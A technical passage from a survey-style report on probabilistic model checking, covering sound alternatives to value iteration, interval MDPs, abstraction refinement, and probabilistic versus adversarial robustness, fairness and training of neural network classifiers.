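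Consider a state that stays put with probability 0.999 and moves to the goal or to failure with probability 0.0005 each. By symmetry, the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0005. This change is smaller than ε = 0.001, so the algorithm stops and returns 0.0005.

A smaller ε reduces the error but doesn't guarantee that it is small, because a small change shows only that the values are moving slowly. In this example the remaining error is always 999 times the last change, so ε = 10⁻⁶ still leaves an error of about 0.001. In another model the factor could be a million.

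Widely used tools have made this error. Haddad and Monmege ran PRISM on a chain of 21 states in a row, starting in the middle. After each step outwards, the chain either takes another or returns to the middle, each with probability 1/2. It finishes at each end with probability 1/2. With ε = 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds, returned 0.000977 and reported convergence without warning. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found that with ε = 10⁻⁶ both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 for an MDP whose true answer is 0.75.

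Hartmanns and Kaminski observe that value iteration comes close enough to the correct result on most published case studies. But it failed on some of them, and its output looks the same whether or not the result is close enough, so the method is not sound in the sense used in this report.

### Closing in from above and below

Haddad and Monmege propose fixing this with interval iteration, which runs two value iterations in parallel. The second starts from 1 everywhere except in states that cannot reach the target, so its values are upper bounds that fall each round. The true probability always lies between the two runs' values, and the algorithm stops when they differ by at most ε.

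In the example with the slow state, the bounds after one round are 0.0005 and 0.9995, which correctly reflects how little is known about the probability at that point. After n rounds the gap is 0.999ⁿ, so reducing it to 0.001 takes 6,905 rounds. On the chain of 21 states, interval iteration needed 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of rounds in advance. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that from every state, under every policy, a path of at most I steps leads to a state where the outcome is settled. Then after every I rounds, the gap is at most 1 − ηᴵ times its previous size. This guarantees convergence, but the bound on the number of rounds can be very large because ηᴵ can be tiny.

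Checking a formula with a threshold requires both probability bounds to lie on the same side of the threshold. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) counts a state as satisfying the formula only if every number between the state's bounds meets the threshold. If the true probability equals the threshold, narrowing the interval may never give an answer.

### Why loops spoil the upper bound

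Interval iteration fails on the message example as it stands. The second run starts with 1 for both "send" and "lost". The new value for "send" is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. For "lost", retrying gives 0.7 but waiting gives 1, so the maximum is again 1. The upper bounds therefore stay at 1, while the lower bounds converge to 0.968 and 0.677.

The cause is that the device can stay in "lost" for ever. This is an example of an *end component*, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can remain for ever and move from any state to any other. Inside it, each state's value can stay high because it is computed from the high values of the others, though none of them leads to the target. The lower bounds avoid this problem because they start at 0 and rise only when there is a path to the target.

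The remedy depends on which end of the range the user wants:

- For the maximum, the algorithm merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that leave it. In the example this deletes "wait". If no action leaves and the component contains no target, its value is 0.
- For the minimum, a policy can simply stay inside, so every end component without a target gets the value 0.

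Both changes preserve the probabilities and give the Bellman equations a unique solution, to which both runs converge. The point is subtle enough that Haddad and Monmege had to correct a theorem in a standard textbook.

### Faster ways to a guaranteed answer

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration gets more information from each round. For a Markov chain, it tracks two numbers per state: x, the probability of having reached the goal within k steps, and y, the probability of still being undecided. Let p be the highest goal probability of any undecided state. From that state, the chain can reach the goal within k steps, or it can still be undecided and then reach the goal with probability at most p. So p ≤ x + yp, which gives p ≤ x/(1 − y). The largest value of x/(1 − y) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on each one's goal probability, and the smallest is a lower bound.

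For the slow state, one step gives x = 0.0005 and y = 0.999, so x/(1 − y) is exactly 0.5. This is the right answer, from the same calculation on which value iteration gave a wrong one. The gains are usually smaller. Over 130 benchmark instances, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

In an MDP the best action can change as the bounds tighten, so the algorithm must not lower the upper bound past the point where another action would become better. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, ignoring this would give an upper bound of 0.29 in the second round, below the true maximum of 0.5. End components still have to be merged first.

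Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound on the true probabilities and then tries to prove it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values barely change, adds a small margin to each, and applies the Bellman equations once to these raised values u. If no value increases, u is an upper bound. Ordinary value iteration starts below u, and raising the inputs of a Bellman equation never lowers its result, so the iteration never exceeds u. Since it converges to the true probabilities, they cannot exceed u either.

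For the slow state, the test is 0.0005 + 0.999u ≤ u, which holds exactly when u is at least 0.5. A first guess of 0.0015 becomes 0.0019985, which is larger, so the algorithm rejects the guess and resumes value iteration with a smaller ε. The test also works with the "wait" loop, where guesses of 0.97 for "send" and 0.68 for "lost" pass, so computing reachability probabilities this way needs no merging.

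The drawback is that the method is incomplete, because in principle it could keep guessing wrong forever. This didn't happen on any of the 94 benchmark instances that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried, and the method usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration. They concluded that there was "no more excuse" for model checkers to produce unsound results. For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues report that optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds and plain value iteration took 0.015.

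### Formally verified implementations

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if the program contains a mistake. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, list examples from probabilistic model checking. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs. Rounding also causes errors, since computers store most probabilities only approximately.

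Kohlen and colleagues proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every inference. They first proved the algorithm correct for exact real numbers, then refined it step by step into low-level code, proving that each step preserves correctness. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true probability stays between them however large the rounding errors are. The gap between the bounds shows how much those errors could matter.

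The final theorem guarantees that the bounds are correct, but not that they meet, because rounding could keep them apart. In tests on 49 benchmark instances with a million to a hundred million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified code was as fast as the unverified versions it replaced, although verified programs are often far slower.

The guarantee applies only once a well-formed MDP is in memory. Unverified code in the surrounding model checker read the user's description, built the states and merged the end components, and an error in that code would lead to correct bounds for the wrong model.

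### Interval MDPs

All these methods treat the transition probabilities as exact, but in practice these probabilities are often estimates. If the first transmission succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and the device always retries, eventual delivery has a probability between 0.85/0.895 ≈ 0.9497 and 0.95/0.965 ≈ 0.984. The original chain comfortably met the threshold of 0.95, but with these estimates it is no longer certain to do so.

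An *interval MDP* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which presents a software package for these models, traces them to work by Givan and colleagues in 2000. After the policy picks an action, "nature" picks probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The robust reading assumes that nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the policy, and the cooperative reading assumes that it picks the best.

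Nature has infinitely many options, but finding the worst one takes only a sort. Suppose the policy wants to reach the target:

1. Give every successor state the lower end of its range.
2. Sort the successors by their current values, lowest first.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each range to its upper end before moving on.

The algorithm then runs an ordinary round of value iteration with these probabilities. It must repeat the sorting every round because the values change. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this procedure converges to correct bounds. It also shows how to extract a policy that achieves at least the lower bound in every MDP within the ranges.

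Volk and colleagues apply this to Orchard by replacing each face's probability of 1/6 with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The lower ends add up to 30/36, and the remaining 6/36 is enough to raise three faces to 7/36. The worst case therefore raises the three faces that are worst for the players in the current position. Sorting finds these faces without listing all 20 ways to pick three out of six. The number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of successors.

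Under the worst choice, the players' best winning probability falls from 0.6314 to 0.4315, and under the most favourable one, it rises to 0.7961. Volk and colleagues note that this small change to the die matters far more than the players' strategy.

Interval iteration also works for MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Haddad and Monmege show how to find and merge the end components of an interval MDP in polynomial time. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines merging with lower and upper bounds for a wider class of uncertain MDPs, and uses optimistic value iteration for speed.

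The robust answer can be too pessimistic, because nature chooses the probabilities separately in each state. In Orchard, it may load the die against apples in one position and against cherries in the next. A real die has the same bias on every throw, so the players' chances with any one die in the range may be higher than 0.4315.

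## Replacing a large model by a small one: abstraction and refinement

The algorithms described so far store a number for every state, so none of them can handle a model of twenty devices on a shared link, which has 10¹² states. Model checkers therefore try to merge states and check the smaller model that results. This loses no precision when the merged states behave alike. Merging states that behave differently can shrink the model much further, but the smaller model then gives only bounds on the true probability.

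### Merging states that behave alike

If the devices are identical and the property doesn't single any of them out, as in "every message eventually arrives", then only the number of devices in each state matters. There are 1,771 ways to divide twenty devices among four states, so 1,771 states can replace the original 10¹².

This is an example of *probabilistic bisimulation*, which divides the states into blocks so that any two states in the same block have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each block. In an MDP, every action of one state must have a matching action in the other that moves into each block with the same probability. Each block then becomes a single state of a smaller model. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker note that this preserves the truth of PCTL formulas and the probabilities of LTL formulas, and that efficient algorithms find the coarsest such division.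 The usual algorithm starts with one block for each combination of labels. It separates any two states in a block that differ in their probability of moving into some block, and stops when no such pair remains.

*Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, found that merging bisimilar states could reduce a model to a size logarithmic in that of the original. In many cases, merging the states and checking the smaller model also took less time than checking the original chain. This is unusual in ordinary model checking, probably because searching a graph takes so much less time than solving the equations that probabilistic model checking requires.

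Bisimulation has two drawbacks. The algorithms typically need the whole reachable state space before they can merge any states, so they don't help when the model doesn't fit in memory. The probabilities also have to match exactly, so two states that reach the goal with probabilities 0.2 and 0.2001 are not merged.

### Merging states that behave differently

Suppose a chain starts in state s and moves to u or v with probability 1/2 each. It reaches the goal with probability 0.2 from u and 0.6 from v, and otherwise it fails. The probability of reaching the goal from s is therefore 0.4.

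Merging u and v into one block gives a smaller model that no longer distinguishes the two states. The block has one action for each state instead, and one action reaches the goal with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.6. The chain has become an MDP, and its minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching the goal, 0.2 and 0.6, enclose the true value. These bounds are enough to show that the probability is at most 0.7, but not to decide whether it is at most 0.5. Deciding that requires splitting u and v again, which restores the exact answer.

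The general construction gives each block a copy of every action of every state in it. The probability of moving to another block is the sum of the probabilities of moving to that block's states. The original can be a chain or an MDP, and Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, in *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, state the guarantee as follows:

Pmin(abstract) ≤ Pmin(original) ≤ Pmax(original) ≤ Pmax(abstract)

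This is because some policy in the abstract model can reproduce anything that happens in the original. In the example, the policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Other policies may not correspond to anything in the original, and they make the range too wide.

Alternatively, the abstraction can keep only the lowest and highest probability of each transition, which gives a chain with intervals, as in an interval MDP. A formula can then be true, false or unknown. For the merged block, "the goal is reached with probability at least 0.1" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is unknown.

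The bounds can also be useless. If we put s into the block with u and v, the step from s becomes an action that leads from the block back to itself. A run takes this step once in the original model, but a policy can repeat it forever in the abstract one, so the minimum drops to 0. The "wait" action in the previous section caused the same problem, but here the merging created the loop. Dehnert and colleagues give a five-state MDP whose true minimum and maximum probabilities are 0.2 and 1. Merging three of the states creates such a loop, and the abstract model gives bounds of 0 and 1, which hold for any probability.

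### Letting counterexamples choose the splits

Everything therefore depends on which states to merge. Edmund Clarke and four co-authors published an automatic way to find out in 2000, for ordinary model checking. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, starts with very few blocks and repeats four steps:

1. Build the abstract model for the current blocks.
2. Check the property on it. If the property holds there, it holds in the original, and the procedure stops.
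3. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the model checker returns and test whether the original can behave in the same way. If it can, the property is false, and the procedure stops.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is *spurious*: the merging created it. Split a block so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 1.

On a finite model this always ends, provided that every round splits at least one block. On an infinite model it may not.

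In ordinary model checking, the counterexample to a safety property is a single path, and step 3 is to check whether that path exists in the original model. This check is more complicated in probabilistic model checking, because it can take several paths together to refute an upper bound, like the two that refuted the bound of 0.95 in the message example.

If a claim of the form "at most p" is false, a finite set of paths is always enough to refute it. Refuting a claim of the form "less than p" may take infinitely many paths. For example, a device that retries until it succeeds delivers its message with probability 1, so the claim "less than 1" is false, but any finite set of its paths has total probability below 1. To find a smallest set, the algorithm collects paths in decreasing order of probability. It can use standard shortest-path methods, because replacing each transition probability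 by its negative logarithm turns the most probable path into the shortest one.

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use small MDPs as counterexamples. They consider a larger class of PCTL safety properties, and show that for some of them no set of paths, tree or Markov chain can serve as a counterexample. Finding the smallest MDP counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

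### Predicate abstraction for probabilistic programs

Refinement would save little if the model checker had to build the full model first. *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories* (Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns) avoids this by applying *predicate abstraction* directly to the program text. A predicate is a statement about the program's variables that is true or false in each state, such as i < N. States that agree on all the predicates form a block, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ blocks, even if the program has infinitely many states. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints finds which transitions between blocks are possible.

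*Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) added refinement. Its counterexample is an abstract policy whose probability of reaching a bad state exceeds the bound p. The algorithm examines the paths of this policy from most to least probable, and uses the solver to check whether the program can follow each one. This check is non-probabilistic, because a path fixes the outcome of every choice and every random step. Let r be the total probability of the paths confirmed so far, and m the total of those not yet examined. If r > p, the counterexample is real. If r + m ≤ p, it is spurious, since even confirming all the remaining paths would not bring the total above p. Otherwise, the algorithm examines the next path.

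We can apply this to the small chain, with u and v merged, "the goal" as the bad state, and the bound "at most 0.5". The policy that always takes v's action gives the abstract maximum of 0.6. It reaches the goal by two paths, one for each outcome of the random step from s, each with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Only the path through v exists in the original chain, because u has no such action. So r = 0.3 and m = 0, and the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the block gives the exact value of 0.4, which proves the bound.

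A program may also have several initial states, and there may be no single one from which two given paths are both possible. The probabilities of those paths can't be added, because a run starts in only one state. Hermanns and colleagues use the solver to find the initial state from which the possible paths have the highest total probability.

When a path is spurious, the solver's proof that it is impossible also supplies a new predicate. In one of their examples, a counter i starts at 0, N is greater than 2, and the claim is that the program reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.3. The first abstraction tracks only whether i = 0, whether i < N and whether the state is bad, and it gives a probability of 1 for reaching a bad state. Its most probable path, with probability 0.81, increases i twice and arrives at i ≥ N, which is impossible because i is then 2. The remaining paths have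 a total probability of 0.19, which is below 0.3, so ruling out this one path is enough to show that the counterexample is spurious. The proof yields the predicate i < N − 1, and adding it lets the next round establish the claim.

The savings from abstraction depend on how much of the model the property involves. Hermanns and colleagues compared their tool with PRISM on a wireless network protocol in which stations wait longer after each collision, counting up to a limit. They computed the probability that a station's counter reaches 3. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 increased the full model from 5.2 million to 12.6 million states and PRISM's running time from 93 to 302 seconds. The abstract model stayed at about 34,000 states, and their tool's running time rose only from 72 to 88 seconds, because refinement never had to distinguish counter values above 3. For one property of a file transfer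 protocol, though, nearly every detail mattered. The abstract model ended up about as large as the original, at 10,000 states, and the tool took 91 seconds where PRISM took 26. The tool proved a different property of the same protocol for all file lengths above 16 at once in a few seconds, using an infinite model that PRISM cannot check.

The sets of paths can themselves become a bottleneck. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends the method to systems controlled by neural networks, and there the set grew beyond 10,000 paths on 8 of 32 benchmark instances. *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (2025) goes further in separating probability from program logic. Its abstraction deals only with sequences of program statements, so existing methods for non-random programs can handle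 that part unchanged.

### Keeping two kinds of choice apart

If the original model is already an MDP, merging states mixes its own choices with those the abstraction adds. Suppose that u and v each have two actions, which reach the goal with probability 0.2 or 0.7 from u and 0.4 or 0.9 from v. As before, s leads to u or v with probability 1/2 each, so the true minimum from s is 0.3 and the true maximum is 0.8. The merged block has all four actions, so the abstract MDP gives only the bounds 0.2 and 0.9 for both values.

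Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, give the two kinds of choice to two players. Player 1 picks a state from the block, which is the choice that merging created. Player 2 then picks one of that state's actions, which is the system's own choice. To bound the minimum, player 2 always minimises, and the model checker solves the game twice: once with player 1 also minimising, for the lower bound, and once with player 1 maximising, for the upper bound. For the maximum, player 2 always maximises. In the example this gives:

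| True value from s | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The game shows that the minimum probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.4, so the claim that every policy reaches it with probability at least 0.5 is false. The abstract MDP was not enough to decide this claim.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the method on Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device joining a network picks an address at random and asks the other devices whether it is taken. With 8 existing devices and 64 addresses, the MDP has 838,905 states and the game has 881 blocks. They chose the blocks by hand, and much of the reduction comes from replacing the 64 addresses with two values, "free" and "in use", so the game doesn't grow with the number of addresses. The minimum expected time to finish is 8.145 seconds, and the bounds from the game are 8.109 and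 8.219.

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, automated that choice. If the two bounds differ, then in at least one block player 1 picks one state for the lower bound and another for the upper, and the algorithm splits that block to separate them. In the example, player 1 picks u for the lower bounds and v for the upper ones, so the algorithm separates u and v. A finer division never loosens the bounds, and on a finite model repeated splitting eventually brings them as close as the user asks.

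Their program started with three blocks (the initial states, the target states and everything else) and reduced a Zeroconf model of 2.1 million states to 855 blocks, with the bounds within 0.01% of each other. But the run took 55 minutes, and the program built the full MDP first. Another model, of a randomized consensus protocol, took more than nine hours.

The game can also become large, because player 1 may need a separate option for every combination of actions available somewhere in the block. Menu-based abstraction makes the game smaller by having player 1 pick a program command and player 2 pick the state in which to carry it out, but the bounds are looser. In the five-state MDP of Dehnert and colleagues, the original game bounds the minimum between 0 and 0.2, and splitting one block then gives exactly 0.2. With the original blocks, the menu-based game again gives bounds of 0 and 1.

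Every choice of game leaves a trade-off between precision and computation, which also arises when verifiers of neural networks split a network's input space. The closer the true probability is to the threshold, the more splitting it takes to decide which side it lies on, and time or memory may run out first. On ten of their 32 instances, Vinzent and colleagues could only bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state between 0.1 and 1. Kattenbelt and colleagues show that if the first blocks keep bisimilar states together, refinement never separates them, so in the worst case it ends with the bisimulation blocks, which give exact answers.

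## What it means for a network to be robust with a given probability

A feed-forward classifier has no runs for a property to describe, so robustness properties concern the inputs near a reference input x. In this section, f(x) is the network's decision on x, x + δ is a perturbed input, and the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is the largest change it makes to any single input number.

### Two definitions

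*Adversarial robustness* at x within distance ε requires that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Probabilistic robustness* needs two more ingredients, a distribution D of perturbations no larger than ε and a threshold η. It requires that

Pr(f(x + δ) = f(x)) ≥ η, when δ is drawn from D.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, trace the first formal version to Webb and colleagues (2019). Many papers use the true label instead of f(x), so a network cannot count as robust on an image it misclassifies.

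The second definition differs from the first as PCTL differs from CTL, and a three-state Markov chain makes this correspondence precise. From state x, the chain moves to "same" with the probability that the noise leaves the network's decision unchanged, and otherwise to "changed". The PCTL formula P≥η [X same] then expresses probabilistic robustness.

For adversarial robustness, the model is an MDP in which the state x has one action for each allowed δ, and each action leads to "same" or "changed" with certainty. An attacker is a policy that chooses δ. The minimum probability of reaching "same" over all policies is 1 if the network is adversarially robust at x and 0 otherwise, because the attacker can then choose a δ that leads to "changed".

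A noise distribution is also a policy, one that chooses its action at random. Probabilistic robustness concerns the chain induced by one such policy, while adversarial robustness concerns all policies. Minimizing probabilistic robustness over all noise distributions therefore gives adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues prove this for averages over a population of inputs.

Setting η to 1 also makes the two notions nearly equivalent. A network's outputs vary continuously with its input, so if another class scores strictly higher at some perturbed input, it also does so in a small region around that input, and uniform noise lands in that region with positive probability. The two notions can then differ only when classes tie. In practice, the guarantees at η = 0.999999 and η = 1 can differ greatly.

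### Attack and noise on the same classifier

Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image and compares the total with a cut-off. For our reference image, the total is 80ε below the cut-off, so the classifier errs exactly when the perturbations add up to more than 80ε.

An attacker who may change each input by up to ε can change the classification with only about a tenth of that allowance. Raising all 784 inputs by 0.103ε increases their sum by 784 × 0.103ε ≈ 80.8ε, which is enough, so the classifier is far from adversarially robust.

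Now suppose the perturbations are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each has mean 0 and variance ε²/3, so their sum has a standard deviation of √(784/3) ε ≈ 16.2ε. An error requires a sum at least 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about four in ten million under the normal approximation. That approximation may be inaccurate this far into the tail, but a standard exponential bound proves that the probability is below five in a million. The classifier is therefore probabilistically robust for η = 0.99999.

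An attacker's changes to the inputs all push the output in the same direction, so their total effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas random changes mostly cancel and their total effect grows only with the square root of that number. The gap between worst-case robustness and robustness with a given probability can therefore be larger for networks with more inputs.

The small probability depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the noise range doubles, the same classifier's error rate rises to about 1 in 150. Correlation between inputs matters even more. When the lighting changes, for example, all 784 inputs might shift by the same amount, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Each pixel on its own has the same distribution as before, but the classifier errs whenever the shift exceeds 0.102ε, which has a probability of about 45%.

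### What is random, and for which inputs

Noise on one input is only one of the places where a robustness statement can put its randomness:

| What is random | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| The perturbation | Sensor noise leaves the decision on this image unchanged with probability at least 0.999 |
| The input | For 90% of future images, the decision is correct and no perturbation up to ε changes it |
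| The weights | A network drawn from this distribution is adversarially robust at this image with probability at least 0.95 |
| Sampling inside the classifier | Whatever perturbation up to ε an attacker adds, class 3 wins more than half of the votes on noisy copies of the image |

Bayesian networks have random weights. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that networks usually have far more weights than inputs, so verifying Bayesian networks means handling much higher-dimensional distributions. The last row describes randomized smoothing, where the defender adds the noise and the attacker must choose a perturbation before knowing what that noise will be.

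A *local* statement is about one reference input, which someone has to choose. A *global* statement covers all inputs or a whole population of them. The obvious global version of adversarial robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε to receive the same decision. No useful classifier can satisfy this when inputs vary continuously, because a network that uses two classes has a boundary between them, and some pairs of close inputs lie on opposite sides of it.

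Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this by asking only about likely pairs. They draw two inputs x and x′ from the distribution of real inputs, write F for the network's numerical outputs, and require

Pr(‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ η.

Under this definition, if two random inputs are close, the distance between their outputs is probably at most k times the distance between the inputs. The definition is weak because it depends on a very rare event, since two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a small ε of each other.

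Another global statement keeps the attacker and makes only the reference input random. *Robust accuracy* is the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and adversarially robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual measure in the literature. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a guarantee of this kind to save computation. It replaces a slow robustness check with a fast one and limits how often, over future inputs, the fast check approves a decision that an attacker has flipped. With that limit set at 5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the fast check evaluated the network once per image instead of 1,950 times, and it certified 56% of images instead of 70%. The guarantee holds on average, so the false approvals could all fall in one class of image.

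A probability over noise can also be nested inside a probability over inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) measures the share of images on which the network gives the correct label for at least a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations. As with nested P operators in PCTL, the outer probability depends only on whether the inner one meets its threshold. For ρ = 0.01, a network that withstands 98.9% of perturbations on every image scores 0. A network that withstands every perturbation on half the images and none on the rest scores 50%, though its average over all images is much lower (50% against 98.9%).

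### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

Some properties concern a random input with no perturbation at all. Suppose a network decides who gets credit. *Demographic parity* compares how often it says yes to two groups of applicants:

Pr(yes | disadvantaged) / Pr(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ.

Boetius and colleagues give 0.8 as a common choice for γ. A network that approves 30% of disadvantaged applicants and 40% of advantaged ones has a ratio of 0.75, so it fails at that threshold.

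Each conditional probability is a quotient of two ordinary ones, so the left-hand side equals p₁p₄ / (p₂p₃), where

- p₁ is the probability that a random applicant is disadvantaged and gets a yes
- p₂ is the probability that the applicant is disadvantaged
- p₃ and p₄ are the same two probabilities for the advantaged group.

Each of these is the probability that a random input, together with the network's output on it, meets some condition. Probabilistic robustness has the same form but involves only one such probability. PCTL cannot express demographic parity directly, because its P operator compares one probability with a fixed number. Boetius and colleagues therefore define the general problem as deciding whether some function of several such probabilities is at least 0.

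The fairness counterpart to adversarial robustness is *dependency fairness*, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, always receive the same decision. Here the "for every" property is the easier one to satisfy. A network that does not take the attribute as an input satisfies it automatically, even if other inputs, such as a postcode, reveal the attribute and approval rates differ widely between groups. Boetius and colleagues therefore reject dependency fairness as insufficient.

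### The case for a probabilistic requirement, and against it

Mangal and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness is too strong a requirement when nobody is attacking the network, because nearby inputs are not all equally likely and a failure on a highly unlikely one may be acceptable. The linear classifier above is a good example, since it fails an adversarial requirement because of an error that independent noise almost never produces. Brau and colleagues, who study worst-case guarantees, agree that adversarial perturbations rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

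The main objection is that attackers do not choose perturbations at random. Wang and colleagues tested a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range. Among correctly classified images, uniform noise left the decision correct 97.21% of the time. A strong automated attack changed the decision on every image, so a high probability of robustness under random noise is not evidence of security.

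Mangal and colleagues accept this and restrict their definition to non-adversarial settings. Even in those settings, rare failures add up. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day. If every picture were as close to the cut-off as our reference image, with fresh noise each time, the linear classifier would make about one error a day.

A second objection is that someone has to assume the distribution, and the correlated noise above showed how much the result can depend on it. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, which gives a precise probability, but possibly for the wrong distribution. Wang and colleagues propose taking the lowest probability over a set of distributions. The input is then still random, but its distribution is the worst case in the set, as in the robust reading of an interval MDP.

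To find a bad distribution, the method trains a small auxiliary network to generate noise that makes the classifier err as often as possible. The classifier that scored 97.21% under uniform noise scored 76.29% under the learned noise. The true minimum may be much lower, because the search covers only mixtures of a few bell curves and can get stuck. The results suggest that it got stuck. Noise that may depend on the image can do anything that fixed noise can, so its minimum cannot be higher. Yet the search reached 73.25% with fixed noise and only 84.17% with image-dependent noise. The method can show that a classifier is fragile, but its score is not a guaranteed lower bound.

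### Training for probabilistic robustness

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss that an attack algorithm can find within distance ε of each training image. Noise training minimises the average loss over random perturbations.

Robey and colleagues' method lies between the two. For a tolerance ρ, let u be the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Minimising u directly is difficult, so they minimise the average loss over the worst fraction ρ, which is never below u. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the loss is 2 on 5% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. Then u is 0.1 and is unaffected by the high losses, while the average over the worst tenth is 1.05. In each training step, the algorithm draws random perturbations,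 moves a cut-off until a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it, and changes the weights to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the cut-off.

They also prove, for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes, that probabilistic robustness barely reduces ordinary accuracy when the classifier has many inputs. For any fixed ρ above 0, the loss in accuracy shrinks like one over the square root of the number of inputs, but for ρ = 0 it does not vanish. The loss shrinks because, as in the 784-input example, random noise hardly moves the input vector in any one direction.

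On 88.55% of CIFAR-10 test images, their network gave the correct label for at least 99% of perturbations of up to 8/255. The figure was 82.32% for a standard form of adversarial training and 79.17% for ordinary training. Under attack, however, their network classified only 0.71% of images correctly, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks in *PRBench* and found, by contrast, that adversarial training usually gives more probabilistic robustness than methods designed to provide it. They describe this robustness as coming "for free". On CIFAR-10, at about the same distance, adversarial training scored 98.01% on the measure introduced by Robey and colleagues, whose own method scored 92.56%.

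Much of the disagreement comes from which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and consider it a flaw that the earlier evaluation included the others. Dividing the figures of Robey and colleagues by each network's ordinary accuracy gives roughly 94% for their method and 98% for adversarial training, which reverses the order. Multiplying the benchmark's figures by ordinary accuracy instead puts plain noise training ahead, with about 89% of all images both correct and stable. Adversarial training leaves about 82%, because it lowers ordinary accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83%. It therefore gives fewer correct answers under slight noise, but at four times the distance it is ahead by either measure.

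Newer methods try to keep the advantages of both. The benchmark includes a hybrid from 2025 that searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples and trains on it. It reached 98.24% with an ordinary accuracy of 86.35%, and it withstood attacks almost as well as adversarial training. However, each pass through the training data took 160 seconds instead of 30.

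*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, expressed through the distance between two distributions. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a simple inequality. A network that misclassifies an image gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the usual loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average loss under noise is L, the probability of an error is therefore at most L/0.69, and an average loss of 0.0069 is enough for 99% robustness. Noise training also aims to minimise L, but the paper introduces a new way to estimate it, which samples perturbations that are likely to fool the network and gives the most extreme ones less weight. In the paper's experiments, this consistently improved probabilistic robustness.

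### How hard the two questions are

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

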